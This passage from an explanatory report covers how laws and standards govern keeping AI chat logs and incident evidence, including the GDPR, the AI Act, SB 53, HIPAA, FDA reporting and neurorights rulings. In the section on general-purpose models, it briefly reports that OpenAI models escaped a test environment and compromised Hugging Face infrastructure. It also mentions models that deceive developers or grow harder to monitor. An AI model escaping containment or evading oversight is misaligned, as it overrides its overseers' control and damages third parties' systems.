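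The provider should write down why it is keeping this session, who may open it and when it will review the decision. If the time limit passes without a claim, the provider should delete the recording. Keeping the session for a flat five years would be easier to administer, but the provider would have more difficulty justifying it.

If Lena asks the provider in May 2028 to erase everything, it could keep the event record for the rest of the six months, but the transcript and audio only as far as the expected claim requires. The GDPR also lets her require the provider to keep a recording it no longer needs, and restrict its other uses, if she needs the recording for a legal claim. This could help an investigation, but she would have to ask before the provider deleted the recording.

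### When a log is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company could keep an anonymous log indefinitely under that law. Data is anonymous if no one has means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In September 2025 the EU's highest court clarified how this test applies when one organisation passes pseudonymised data to another.

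*Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises the case, *EDPS v SRB*. After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU bodies, that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

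The court held that an opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it. It also held that the same pseudonymised data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. However, the SRB's duty to tell commenters about recipients of their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. It therefore had to tell commenters about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

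*Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* (Chiara, 2025) calls this a relative approach. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, but these use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

For example, the companion's maker might pseudonymise 10,000 sessions and send them to a university that studies missed crises. The sessions would remain personal data for the maker, which would have to tell users that the university receives them. They might be anonymous for the university if its researchers had no key and no other realistic way to identify anyone.

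That is hard to establish for transcripts, given the re-identification methods that Lermen and colleagues tested. The university would have a better case if it received only mood labels, model versions and the week of each session. It could use those fields to check whether an update made errors more common, but not to find out what happened to Lena.

The Commission has proposed writing a relative test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person it relates to, even if a later recipient could. Supporters believe this would codify the court's ruling. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it would narrow the definition well beyond the ruling.

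The proposal came out in November 2025 in the same package as the AI Act amendments, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes as the package's AI-specific strand. The amendments became law in July but left the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged, because the wording on personal data was in a separate bill.

### The two logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to turn Article 12 into detailed instructions. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the capabilities and information model for logging events in AI systems. Voting on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), closed in February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that it had reached the final draft stage by June. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and connects it to the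 AI Act.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, defines an event as a change in a system's state or circumstances, such as a change in a sensor reading, a drop in accuracy or a new security status. The definition also covers an expected change that does not happen. This could help in Lena's case, where the important event was a warning that never appeared.

If a provider's risk assessment identifies a situation that could cause irreversible harm, the draft standard requires it to keep logs "until the harm can be identified and attributed". For a companion app whose risks include suicide, that could be longer than six months. If the final standard keeps this rule, providers will have a better reason for longer storage than the possibility of a lawsuit. The rule could not override the GDPR, so they would still have to limit the logs to what they need to investigate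 such harm.

The draft sets a more modest aim for traceability under Article 12. The logs should let an authority or provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to check that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. An app could pass that check and still harm someone. If the version on sale was bad at recognizing distress, the logs might show that the app worked as designed but not why it misjudged Lena.

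The draft's requirements on storage, retention, log protection and privacy together take up less than a page, and none of its headings covers who may open a log. The provider will therefore need its own access rules, based on the GDPR.

Neither standard yet gives companies legal certainty. Providers are presumed to comply with part of the Act if they follow the matching "harmonised" standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only a standard on quality management had this status. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. Earlier standards for the Act missed two deadlines, so providers may have to design their logs before this one is available.

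### General-purpose models and California's SB 53

Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents, whether or not a product is high-risk. They can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. In November 2025 the Commission issued a reporting form that follows the Code's Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. California has had a similar law, SB 53, since January 2026.

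| | Article 73 | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter | Developers of frontier models |
| Who receives the report | National authorities or the AI Office | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
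| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Keeping records | Logs for at least 6 months, under Articles 19 and 26 | Incident documentation for at least 5 years | No general rule for activity logs |

The Code comes closest to requiring the evidence an investigator would want. A report should include a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that contributed to those outputs. The company must keep the information it gathers for at least five years after the incident or after creating the document, whichever is later. But the Code does not require companies to keep every ordinary conversation in case one becomes relevant. If a company deletes a chat after 30 days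 and learns of the harm on day 60, it can no longer retain that chat under the five-year rule.

SB 53 requires much less detail. An incident report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it in a short, plain statement, and say whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law's five-year retention rule covers only the unredacted versions of safety documents that a company publishes with redactions. A developer could therefore file a proper report and later delete the activity log behind it, unless another law or a legal hold required keeping it.

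SB 53 also covers fewer incidents. It applies to harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also applies to certain cases of stolen models, loss of control and models deceiving their developers. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall below the casualty threshold. The Code has no such threshold, so a similar attack in the EU might be covered if the model had contributed to it.

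In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, the companies' changes to their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

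The main evidence about the escape is the log of OpenAI's own test, which probably contains little about anyone's private life. Keeping such logs for years would intrude on privacy much less than keeping recordings of people talking to a companion app.

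## Health records and medical devices

Hospitals must keep intimate records because doctors need them to treat patients, and US lawmakers have had decades to reconcile those records with confidentiality. US law requires hospitals to log who opens a patient's file and to report serious injuries involving medical devices. It also lets them share records after removing identifying details, and it shields some of their internal analyses of mistakes from use in lawsuits. An AI system in a hospital can be subject to all four sets of rules, but most consumer chatbots are subject to none of them, even when people tell them the same things.

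### Logs of access and logs of content

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, is the main US law on medical confidentiality. It applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the "business associates" that handle patient information for them. A company that runs an assistant for a hospital's patients is normally a business associate.

eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires these organisations to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. Each user must have a unique name or number, and only people and software programs with access rights may open the records. A typical entry might show that user 2207 opened a patient's medication list at 2.14 a.m. The rule leaves the exact fields to the hospital and does not require a copy of what the user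 read or wrote.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires organisations to keep their security policies, and records of any actions they must document under the security rules, for six years. The text does not mention audit logs, so hospitals have to decide whether the requirement covers their logs. State law mostly governs how long medical records must be kept, as HIPAA sets no retention period for them. Patients can usually get a copy of their record within 30 days of asking, but HIPAA gives them no general right to see the log of who opened it.

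Hospitals use access logs mainly to catch staff who look up neighbours or celebrities, but the logs can also help explain an AI system's mistake. Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends a painkiller that is dangerous with the blood thinner a patient takes. The conversation may not show why it gave that advice. If the access log shows that the assistant never opened the patient's medication list, the cause may be its permissions or its connection to the records system. If it opened the list a few seconds before answering, the model more likely failed to account for the drug. Investigators would still need the conversation, because the access log doesn't record the advice. They may also need the medication list as it stood that day, since a nurse could have corrected it afterwards.

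Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* that hospitals review such cases by adapting the surgical morbidity and mortality conference, a meeting where staff reconstruct a bad outcome without assigning blame. The hospital would preserve the prompt, the output, the user's role, the clinical context, the model version, what the screen showed and any available logs. Frontline staff would record the clinical facts, and investigators would add the technical ones. If logs are missing, the review would go ahead and record their absence as a weakness that the hospital may need to correct.

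One of the paper's illustrative cases involves methotrexate, a drug that people with arthritis usually take once a week and that can be fatal if taken daily. The patient's medication history had transferred incompletely, a pill bottle from elsewhere suggested daily doses, and the AI system accepted that dosage. An access log would not reveal the mistake, because reviewers would need the text that the system received. Two clinicians classified the trigger, mechanism, effect on care and remedy in five such cases and agreed on all 20 judgements. But the cases were illustrations, and the clinicians' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so the result is weak evidence about how the method would work on real incidents. The framework also excludes patients' own use of consumer AI.

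### Two routes to de-identification

HIPAA does not restrict how an organisation uses de-identified health information, how long it keeps the information or who receives it. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* describes the two permitted methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, email addresses and medical record numbers, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis.

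Safe Harbor is easier to apply than expert determination, but it requires removing all dates connected with a patient except the year. Without those dates, an investigator could not tell whether a dangerous reply came before or after a software update unless the log also contained the model version. An expert might approve a log that counts days from the patient's first message, which would preserve the sequence without giving the dates.

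The method also leaves revealing details in place. In the earlier example of the physics teacher with lupus, Safe Harbor would remove her city but generally not her job or her childhood in Portugal. A hospital that has never tried to identify anyone from such details may have no actual knowledge that it can be done, even if language models have made it easy.

Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces a rule that lets hospitals assign a code for re-identifying a record, provided that they do not derive the code from information about the patient. A researcher who finds that an AI assistant told a patient to stop taking insulin could then ask the hospital to look up the code and call the patient. Under the GDPR, the same records would be pseudonymised and remain personal data for the hospital.

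Under the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, people will be able to apply to a national body from March 2029 for a permit to study most kinds of health data. Permit holders will work in a secure processing environment on anonymous data, or on pseudonymised data if their purpose requires it, and will be able to take out only results that contain no personal data. Access logs must be kept for at least a year. The data can include records from medical devices and wellness apps, and patients can generally opt out. This system would suit a study of how often assistants miss signs of suicide risk across thousands of sessions, but it is not designed for investigating what happened to one patient.

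### Reporting injuries to the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, from brain implants to software that reads scans. Whether an AI product is a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, so a general assistant usually is not one. For products that are, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) sets these duties:

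| Who reports | What they report | Deadline after learning of it | How long they keep the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and nursing homes | Deaths, to the FDA and the manufacturer; serious injuries, to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days | 2 years from the event |
| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries, to the FDA and the manufacturer; malfunctions, to the manufacturer | 30 days | 2 years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer |
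| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, to the FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm, or if the FDA has asked | 2 years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer |

Manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The rule therefore covers some events that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out. A private doctor's office has no duty to report.

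Different people see different versions of a report. The hospital's version includes the patient's name or another identifier, according to eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit*. Before publication, the FDA deletes personal and medical details that would invade the patient's privacy, including the serial numbers of implants. It also removes trade secrets and the names of outsiders who reported voluntarily, and it generally withholds the hospital's name. Patients can ask for everything in a report that concerns them. FDA staff can inspect and copy the company's file, which must explain how the company decided whether to report. The file can refer to the patient's medical record instead of duplicating it.

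The file contains more evidence than the public report, much as Pustozerova and colleagues recommend for attacked AI agents. But it only has to contain information the company has or can refer to. The rules do not require the maker of an AI device to record every prompt and answer in case someone is injured. As under the EU's rules, the maker may therefore delete the most useful evidence and still report on time.

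For many years the public could read medical device reports in a database called MAUDE. In 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to move device reports there by the end of May. The new system publishes reports as they arrive instead of quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that companies' reporting duties did not change. Faster publication will therefore do little to improve the quality of the reports.

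### How well the reports work

Incident reports on AI-enabled medical devices are often of poor quality. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports in the FDA's MAUDE database, linked to 823 AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023, and compared their missing information with that for medical devices in general.

| Missing information | Reports on AI-enabled devices | Reports on devices generally |
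|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Privacy redactions might explain some of these gaps, but much of the information never reached the manufacturers. In one case a user of a blood glucose monitor refused to help the company troubleshoot, and in another the user never replied. A good automatic log could supply the time, the software version and the reading without the user's cooperation.

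Counting reports by category alone can also mislead investigators. Two of the 943 reports recorded a death, but neither narrative indicated that the device was responsible. Another report attributed an injury to a heart-scan service that had missed a patient's disease, but the manufacturer later said a human analyst, not the software, had made the error.

A report about one patient cannot reveal some faults. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since a patient with an 80 per cent chance of disease may still be healthy, but the device is badly miscalibrated. Finding this out requires comparing predictions with outcomes for many people, most of whom suffered no harm. That means keeping data about them too, although each person's predicted probability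 and later diagnosis would be enough, without any conversations or scans.

Many problems may never be reported to the FDA. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports on 903 AI-enabled devices. They found none in either source for 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled. Another seven recalled devices appeared only in the European notices, so MAUDE had reports on just 14 of the 43. These gaps suggest that some problems go unreported, but they don't show how many, because a company can find a fault in its own tests and recall a device before it injures anyone, and the researchers may have missed reports that used a different product name.

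Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used the devices were the most common, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. To investigate these problems, a hospital needs a record of what the user saw and did as well as the software's output. Mui and colleagues' proposal to preserve the user's role and the screen would help.

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, shows how little the public can learn from a report even when the injury is severe. In 2021, Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people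 were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and two patients who had strokes are suing.

These numbers are not enough to show that the AI made TruDi more dangerous, because they do not include how many operations took place in each period. The device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. To settle the question, an investigator would want to compare the position on the surgeon's screen with the instrument's real position, and to know which software calculated the displayed position. One plaintiff's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. Reuters could not check this claim because a court order keeps the records confidential.

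Researchers also struggle to find the relevant reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, published in February 2026, notes that the naming systems for medical devices have no codes specific to AI, so the research team had to screen reports by hand. Reuters matched 1,401 reports to an FDA list of AI-enabled devices, but only about 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The others may describe faults unrelated to AI, such as a flat battery, or AI errors that nobody recognised.

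### Confidential reports to patient safety organisations

Hospital staff may leave embarrassing facts out of incident reports if they expect a lawyer to read them. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is meant to prevent this by protecting certain reports, much as other laws protect recordings of aircraft accidents. A hospital that has made a mistake can analyse it and send the analysis to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body whose main activity must be improving care. Reporting is voluntary, and the Act sets no reporting deadline or retention period.

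The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* calls these analyses "patient safety work product". They are privileged, so courts generally cannot order anyone to produce them, and confidential, so the people who hold them generally cannot disclose them. Both protections continue after most permitted disclosures. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals an identifiable report faces a statutory penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Hospitals may not punish employees for reporting in good faith.

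The exceptions are narrow. A judge can allow a report into a criminal case after examining it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and cannot reasonably be replaced by other evidence. Hospitals can share reports that don't identify any patient, provider or reporter, and can send reports about a regulized product to the FDA. They cannot use the privilege to avoid filing reports that the FDA requires.

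The Act's privilege does not cover a patient's medical record or any other original record, even if the hospital sends a copy to the safety organisation. If an assistant's conversation with a patient is part of the record, the patient can still obtain it and use it in court. The privilege would cover the hospital's later analysis of why the assistant failed.

Patients' lawyers object that the analysis may be what a victim needs most. Suppose a hospital turns off its assistant's suicide alerts because nurses complained about false alarms, and a patient then dies. His family could obtain the conversation and see that no alert followed, but might not learn why. If a manager approved the change by email at the time, the Act does not protect the email, because it exists separately from the safety review. If nobody wrote down the decision until the review, the only account of it may be privileged.

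Courts have sometimes limited the privilege for this reason. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court held that hospitals could not withhold reports required by Florida law by placing them in a patient safety system. Hospitals argue that such rulings make staff less candid. That claim is difficult to test because nobody can count the errors that staff decided not to write down.

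The privilege would do less damage to a family's case if hospitals kept facts separate from analysis. A hospital could store its AI system's version history, alert settings and approvals as ordinary business records, which a court could obtain, while protecting the discussion in which staff admit what they should have noticed. Most AI companies cannot claim the privilege, since the Act protects only licensed health care providers and any others that federal regulations add. OpenAI, for example, could not make its own review of a death linked to ChatGPT privileged by sending it to a patient safety organisation.

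### The same conversation in two settings

Suppose a man called Daniel writes to an assistant that he has been thinking about suicide and cannot tell his wife. The assistant suggests a breathing exercise but does not mention a crisis line or alert anyone. Two days later Daniel attempts suicide and survives with a serious injury. What happens to the evidence depends on whether he was using his hospital's assistant or a consumer chatbot.

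| | Hospital's assistant | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Main privacy rules | HIPAA | State privacy laws, Federal Trade Commission rules and the company's promises |
| How long the conversation lasts | Often years, if the hospital files it in his medical record | With ChatGPT or Claude, until he deletes it and then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Who may read it | Staff and contractors who need it for his care or to run the hospital | Staff and contractors allowed by the company's policy |
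| Log of who read it | HIPAA requires one | No general federal requirement |
| His own copy | A right under HIPAA, usually within 30 days | The company's export tool, and a legal right in some states |
| Report of the injury | Required within 10 working days if the assistant is a medical device that may have contributed | Required of the manufacturer if the chatbot is a medical device |
| Internal analysis | Privileged if the hospital prepares it for a patient safety organisation and sends it there | No patient-safety privilege |

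The hospital's version gives an investigator more evidence, but only if the hospital keeps the conversation. HIPAA does not require it to file every chat. If the vendor sends the hospital a two-line summary and deletes the rest after 30 days, the log of staff access could remain available for six years, but the assistant's reply to Daniel would be gone. The hospital can prevent this by specifying in its contract which conversations the vendor must preserve.

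HIPAA also permits a hospital to warn someone who can help if it believes in good faith that the warning is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. Whether the hospital must warn anyone depends mainly on state law and professional standards. OpenAI set its own threshold for calling the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar. A nurse who read Daniel's message would instead have licensing rules and professional training to follow, but these would help only if the nurse read it in time.

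### Health data outside HIPAA

If Daniel lives in Washington State, his conversation with the consumer chatbot is protected by the My Health My Data Act, which the state passed in 2023 to cover health information outside HIPAA. The Act applies to information that a company can link to a person and that identifies their physical or mental health, including conclusions the company draws from other data. A message about suicide clearly qualifies, and a chatbot's inference that a user is depressed, based on when and how they type, might also qualify.

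A company needs Daniel's consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service he requested, separate consent to share it, and signed authorisation to sell it. He can ask for a copy of the data and a list of the third parties that received it, which could help him find out what the chatbot wrote and where his message went. The company normally has 45 days to respond. If it violates the Act, he can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

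He can also have the data deleted, including from backups, though the company has up to six months to delete the backup copies. The Act lacks the GDPR's general exception for legal claims, so a company that expects a lawsuit over the conversation could face both a request to erase it and a duty to preserve it. The company would probably need to ask a court which should prevail. The Act also sets no minimum retention period, so Daniel cannot use it to recover a conversation the company has already deleted.

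The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies nationwide for unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking a privacy promise. In 2023 BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' email addresses and health information with Facebook and other companies for advertising. The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain health apps outside HIPAA to tell users and the FTC about a breach within 60 days. If the app itself shares data without authorisation, that also counts as a breach. The rule covers products that can draw health information from several sources, so it is more likely to cover an assistant connected to hospital records and a fitness tracker than an ordinary chatbot.

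In 2026, AI companies began selling assistants that connect to users' health data. In January, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users link medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI stores conversations and memories from ChatGPT Health separately from the user's other chats, with additional encryption, and promises not to train its foundation models on them. The same month, Anthropic let paying US subscribers connect their health records to Claude and also promised not to use that data for training. Both companies sell separate products to hospitals, with contracts designed for HIPAA.

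The promises about training do not answer most of the questions about incidents. They do not prevent a court from ordering a company to produce a conversation, or determine how long the company keeps it. HIPAA protects a hospital's original medical record but not the copy that a patient moves to a consumer app. The separate storage works only if users recognise that they are talking about their health. Someone like Daniel might start an ordinary chat by asking how to apologise to his wife, and mention suicide an hour later.

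## Brain data under neurorights law

Some consumer devices collect intimate data without the user typing or saying anything. A headset can record its wearer's brain activity during a game or sleep, and HIPAA usually does not apply because no hospital or insurer is involved. Campaigners call legal protections for brain activity and the information derived from it "neurorights". Chile added such a protection to its constitution in 2021, and its Supreme Court applied it to a headset maker two years later.

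### Girardi v. Emotiv

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped propose the amendment, bought an Insight headset from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. The Insight is a wireless headband that records brain waves through sensors on the head, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). According to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), when Girardi set it up in 2022 he opened an account in Emotiv's cloud and had to accept the company's terms twice. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, but his free licence did not let him export them.

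Girardi complained that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed their account. He also listed risks such as hacking, re-identification and commercial use. Emotiv replied that these risks were hypothetical, that he had expressly consented, and that he had never asked it to stop processing his data. It said it kept personal data only while an account was open and it had legal grounds to do so. It argued that the research data were fully anonymised and so counted as statistics, which Chile's privacy law did not cover.

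On 9 August 2023 the court overturned a lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported that the decision was unanimous and the first of its kind. The judges cited the 2021 amendment, which requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires the law to especially protect brain activity and information derived from it. They also relied on an older statute that requires express, informed consent for research on human beings. Agreeing to use a headset does not imply agreeing to take part in research. Emotiv needed specific consent that stated the research's purpose, and the court held that the company had ignored this requirement in its argument about anonymisation.

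The court also found that Emotiv was selling the Insight without all the necessary authorisations and before the health authority had assessed it. It concluded that the company had violated Girardi's rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy.

Girardi had asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy and stop selling the headset in Chile until it did. The judges instead told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. They also ordered Emotiv to delete, without further formalities, all the data it had stored about his use of the headset.

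The health authority concluded in 2024 that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not market it for diagnosis or treatment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* argues that this leaves no clear regulator for the scores and profiles that such headsets produce. A bill with more detailed rules had passed Chile's Senate and was before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026.

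### What the ruling means for incident recordings

Suppose a company sells earbuds that read brain waves and play sounds to deepen sleep. It wants to keep every recording for a year so it can investigate if the sounds trigger a seizure. After the Girardi ruling, a Chilean user's acceptance of the general terms would be a weak basis for keeping the recordings. The company should ask for separate consent, name incident investigation as the purpose and state the retention period.

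The court also said that information collected for one purpose should not be used for another without the person's knowledge and approval. That reasoning would apply to an incident archive even if the company argued that the consent rule covers scientific research, not finding out why its own product failed.

Anonymising the recordings would not solve the problem. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, describe Emotiv's method as pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation and say the company did not explain how it would prevent re-identification. Emotiv could obey the order to delete Girardi's recordings only if it could find them in its research archive, which would mean they were not anonymous. The earbud maker would also need traceable recordings, because it would have to match the signals to the person who had the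 seizure.

The order contains no exception for evidence, but Girardi had no injury that anyone needed to investigate. A maker facing an injury claim would have a better reason to keep a recording, though it could not rely on this ruling for permission. Makers could instead store recordings on the user's own device and ask for a copy after an incident, but they would run the same risk of losing the evidence as with any log kept only on a phone.

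### Neural data laws in US states

American states that protect brain data have mostly done so by adding it to existing privacy laws, so the rules on consent and deletion come largely from those laws. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the definitions of neural data in the four states that had made this change by mid-2025.

| | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut |
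|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Part of the nervous system | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central only |
| Main limit on the definition | Covers only data used, or intended for use, to identify people | Excludes data inferred from non-neural information | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate | No express exclusion for inferred data |
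| Consent | Required before processing | Not generally required; users can limit some uses if the company infers characteristics from the data | Express consent, with separate consent for further uses | Required before processing |
| Deletion on request | Yes | Yes, for data collected from the user | Yes | Yes |
| Exceptions that could preserve evidence | Security incidents, repairing faults, protecting life, actual or expected legal claims | Security, repairing faults, legal claims | Uncertain for device makers, many of which the law may not cover | Security incidents, repairing faults, protecting life, product recalls, legal claims |

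Two of these laws may cover few brain devices. Montana added its rules to a genetic privacy act that imposes duties only on companies that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Victory suggests that legislators may have kept this limit by accident. Colorado's law covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, which companies typically don't do. A recording that reveals epilepsy could still be sensitive health data under Colorado's general privacy law.

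The exceptions in Colorado, California and Connecticut are clearer about incident evidence than the Chilean ruling is. If a man in Connecticut has a seizure while wearing the sleep earbuds and then asks the maker to delete all his data, the maker could justify keeping that night's recording to find the fault or prepare for a lawsuit. It would have more trouble justifying keeping two years of earlier recordings, although a few might be useful for comparison.

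Connecticut's law also exempts properly de-identified data from most of its rules, so a research archive like Emotiv's might be lawful there if the company met the conditions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a customer who disagreed could not bring a case under it the way Girardi did under Chile's constitution.

Vermont passed a broader law, H.814, in 2026. It recognises rights to mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised access to brain activity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026). But H.814 does not specify how people can exercise these rights, has no enforcement mechanism, and gives companies little guidance on how long to keep a recording.

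### Wristbands and inferred moods

Legislators disagree about whether to protect signals from both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body). The question matters for wristbands such as Meta's Neural Band, which reads electrical activity in the wrist and can detect an intended movement before the hand visibly moves. Some users can write messages with it by tracing letters on a table with a finger.

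Connecticut's definition probably excludes the wristband's signals because they do not come from the brain or spinal cord. California includes peripheral nerves, but Meta could argue that the band measures muscles instead of nerves. In Montana, it could cite the exclusion for "motor activity". Davis Wright Tremaine says the status of such wristbands often depends on unresolved questions of definition.

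A broad definition of neural data can cover almost anything a person does. A record of keystrokes might count, for example, because typing requires signals from the brain to the fingers. Legislators have tried to avoid this result by excluding the physical effects of neural activity and information inferred from them. Victory objects that a company can infer someone's emotional state from heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech, and that this inference may reveal more than a direct measurement of nerves.

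Suppose a headband that measures brain waves and a smartwatch that measures heart rate each give a user a stress score of 82. Under California law, probably only the headband's score is neural data. An employer or insurer could learn the same thing from either score, so this distinction is hard to justify as a way of protecting mental privacy.

The scope of Chile's amendment is also unclear. It protects information "derived from" brain activity, which includes more than the raw signal. But Stanford Law School notes that the ruling did not settle how the law should treat scores and profiles that software later produces.

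### The MIND Act and UNESCO's Recommendation

The proposed Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study data that can reveal thoughts and emotions, and would define neural data in federal law. In May 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported that the bill had not advanced and said it did not expect the bill to advance in an election year. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

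Until then, the main federal protection for consumers' brain data is the FTC's general power against unfair and deceptive practices. That power does not give people a right to see or delete the data a company holds about them. In a 2024 survey cited by Davis Wright Tremaine, the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for stronger protection, found that 29 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies appeared to place no meaningful limits on access to users' neural data.

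UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* says the Recommendation treats neural data as particularly private and calls for strict safeguards against misuse. According to a UNESCO brochure, the Recommendation also covers other data from which someone could infer mental states. This broader coverage avoids the odd result with the two stress scores.

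*From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of speech implants, draws on the UNESCO text and an earlier OECD one to recommend that users control when an implant is active. It also recommends that developers minimise continuous recording, restrict retention and keep logs that others can audit. These aims partly conflict, as do those in Sidhu and colleagues' guidelines for AI logs. Any binding retention period would have to come from national law.

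### Decoding inner speech

Speech implants turn brain signals into text or a synthetic voice for people who can no longer speak clearly. Most require the user to try to speak, which is tiring. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (*Cell*, 2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues tested whether an implant could work from inner speech, meaning words a person imagines without trying to say them. Three of the four participants had ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and the fourth had had a stroke. All had electrodes in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement.

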